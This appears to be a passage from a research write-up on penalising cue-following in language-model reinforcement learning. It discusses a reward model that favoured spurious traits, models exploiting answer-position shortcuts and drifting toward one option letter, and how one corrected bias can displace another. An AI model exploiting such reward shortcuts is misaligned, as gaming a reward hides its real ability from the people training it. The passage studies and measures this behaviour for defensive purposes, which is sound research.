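Scoring answers against an answer key removes many of the ways a model could use other biases to raise a learned reward. In 2026, Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy audited the Skywork reward model from the GRPO experiment. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the audit found that it favoured 10 of 17 candidate traits that a stronger model disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A reward that checks only the final answer gives no credit for any of these. Confident wording therefore cannot raise the reward when a penalty for cue-following is combined with an answer key, though the style of the reasoning may still drift.

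Length penalties can also lower quality, because long responses are often better. Balanced cues on two-option questions avoid this problem because they carry no information about which answer is correct.

The model can still exploit shortcuts in the answer options. Suppose the correct option comes first in 60% of training prompts and the model doesn't know the answer. The reward for correct answers averages 0.60 if the model always chooses the first option and 0.50 if it always follows a balanced cue. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for following a wrong cue changes these averages to 0.50 and 0.25. The advantage of choosing the first option over following the cue therefore grows from 0.10 to 0.25, although the penalty doesn't depend on position. Shuffling the options removes this shortcut but not others, such as a tendency for the correct option to be the longest or the most carefully qualified.

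Rewards without an answer key do less to prevent position habits, such as the Gemma model's drift towards answering D under rate matching. EIT uses a key, but its results on position bias conflict, so they do not show whether its penalty strengthened a position habit.

### When to expect transfer and when displacement

Training a model to resist one cue often reduces the influence of others, as bias-augmented consistency training did. A plausible reason is that different cues share attention heads, so weakening those heads for one cue would weaken them for the rest.

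The theory of substitution leaves out this kind of transfer because it derives the best policy for each prompt separately. Training on prompts that contain an expert's opinion can change responses to prompts that contain a majority claim only through parameters used for both. Shared parameters therefore make transfer more likely between similar cues. Displacement is more likely when either of two habits could determine the same response and training discourages only one of them.

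Training against one bias can weaken a second bias and still make the model follow the second more often when the two conflict. Suppose a majority claim adds 0.8 to the log-odds of the answer it names, an expert's opinion adds 0.4, and the model otherwise favours neither answer. When the majority and the expert disagree, the model gives the expert's answer 40% of the time. Now suppose training removes the majority's influence and halves the expert's. With the expert's opinion alone, the model gives the expert's answer 55% of the time instead of 60%, which looks like successful transfer. But when the majority disagrees, the rate rises from 40% to 55%. Tests with one cue at a time would miss that increase.

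Existing evaluations rarely measure what is needed to detect displacement. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better quality in the optimised model's responses but did not track a stated set of other biases, and thirteen did not measure the quality of such responses. None measured the optimised model's confidence. The survey does not cover reinforcement learning with an answer key. Experiments on cues in that setting have mostly tested whether resistance extends to further cues, which provides better evidence about transfer than about displacement.

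### Measuring several biases after training

A test for displacement needs fresh responses from the trained model, together with responses from the starting model and from a control trained without the cue penalty. The control matters because reinforcement learning changes a model in other ways, and the runs at λ = 0 are what allowed Lamparth and colleagues to attribute the overconfidence to the length penalty. For a penalty on cue-following, useful measurements include:

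- accuracy on clean prompts, both multiple-choice and free-form
- switches towards and away from the cued answer, for several kinds of cue
- accuracy when two cues in the same prompt disagree
- how often the model chooses each option letter, position and relative length
- response length, refusals, and stated confidence compared with accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the evaluation with at least two starting models, since the same correction can help one model and harm another. Trying several penalty strengths would show whether a side effect appears only when the penalty is too strong, as the results at λ = 4 and λ = 8 suggest.

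The default rule reports redirection if any one trait changes significantly, without correcting for the number of tests, so testing many traits creates false alarms. With ten independent traits and a 5% threshold for each, the rule would report redirection about 40% of the time even if the penalty affected none of them. An unexpected change should therefore appear again in runs with new random seeds before it is attributed to the penalty.
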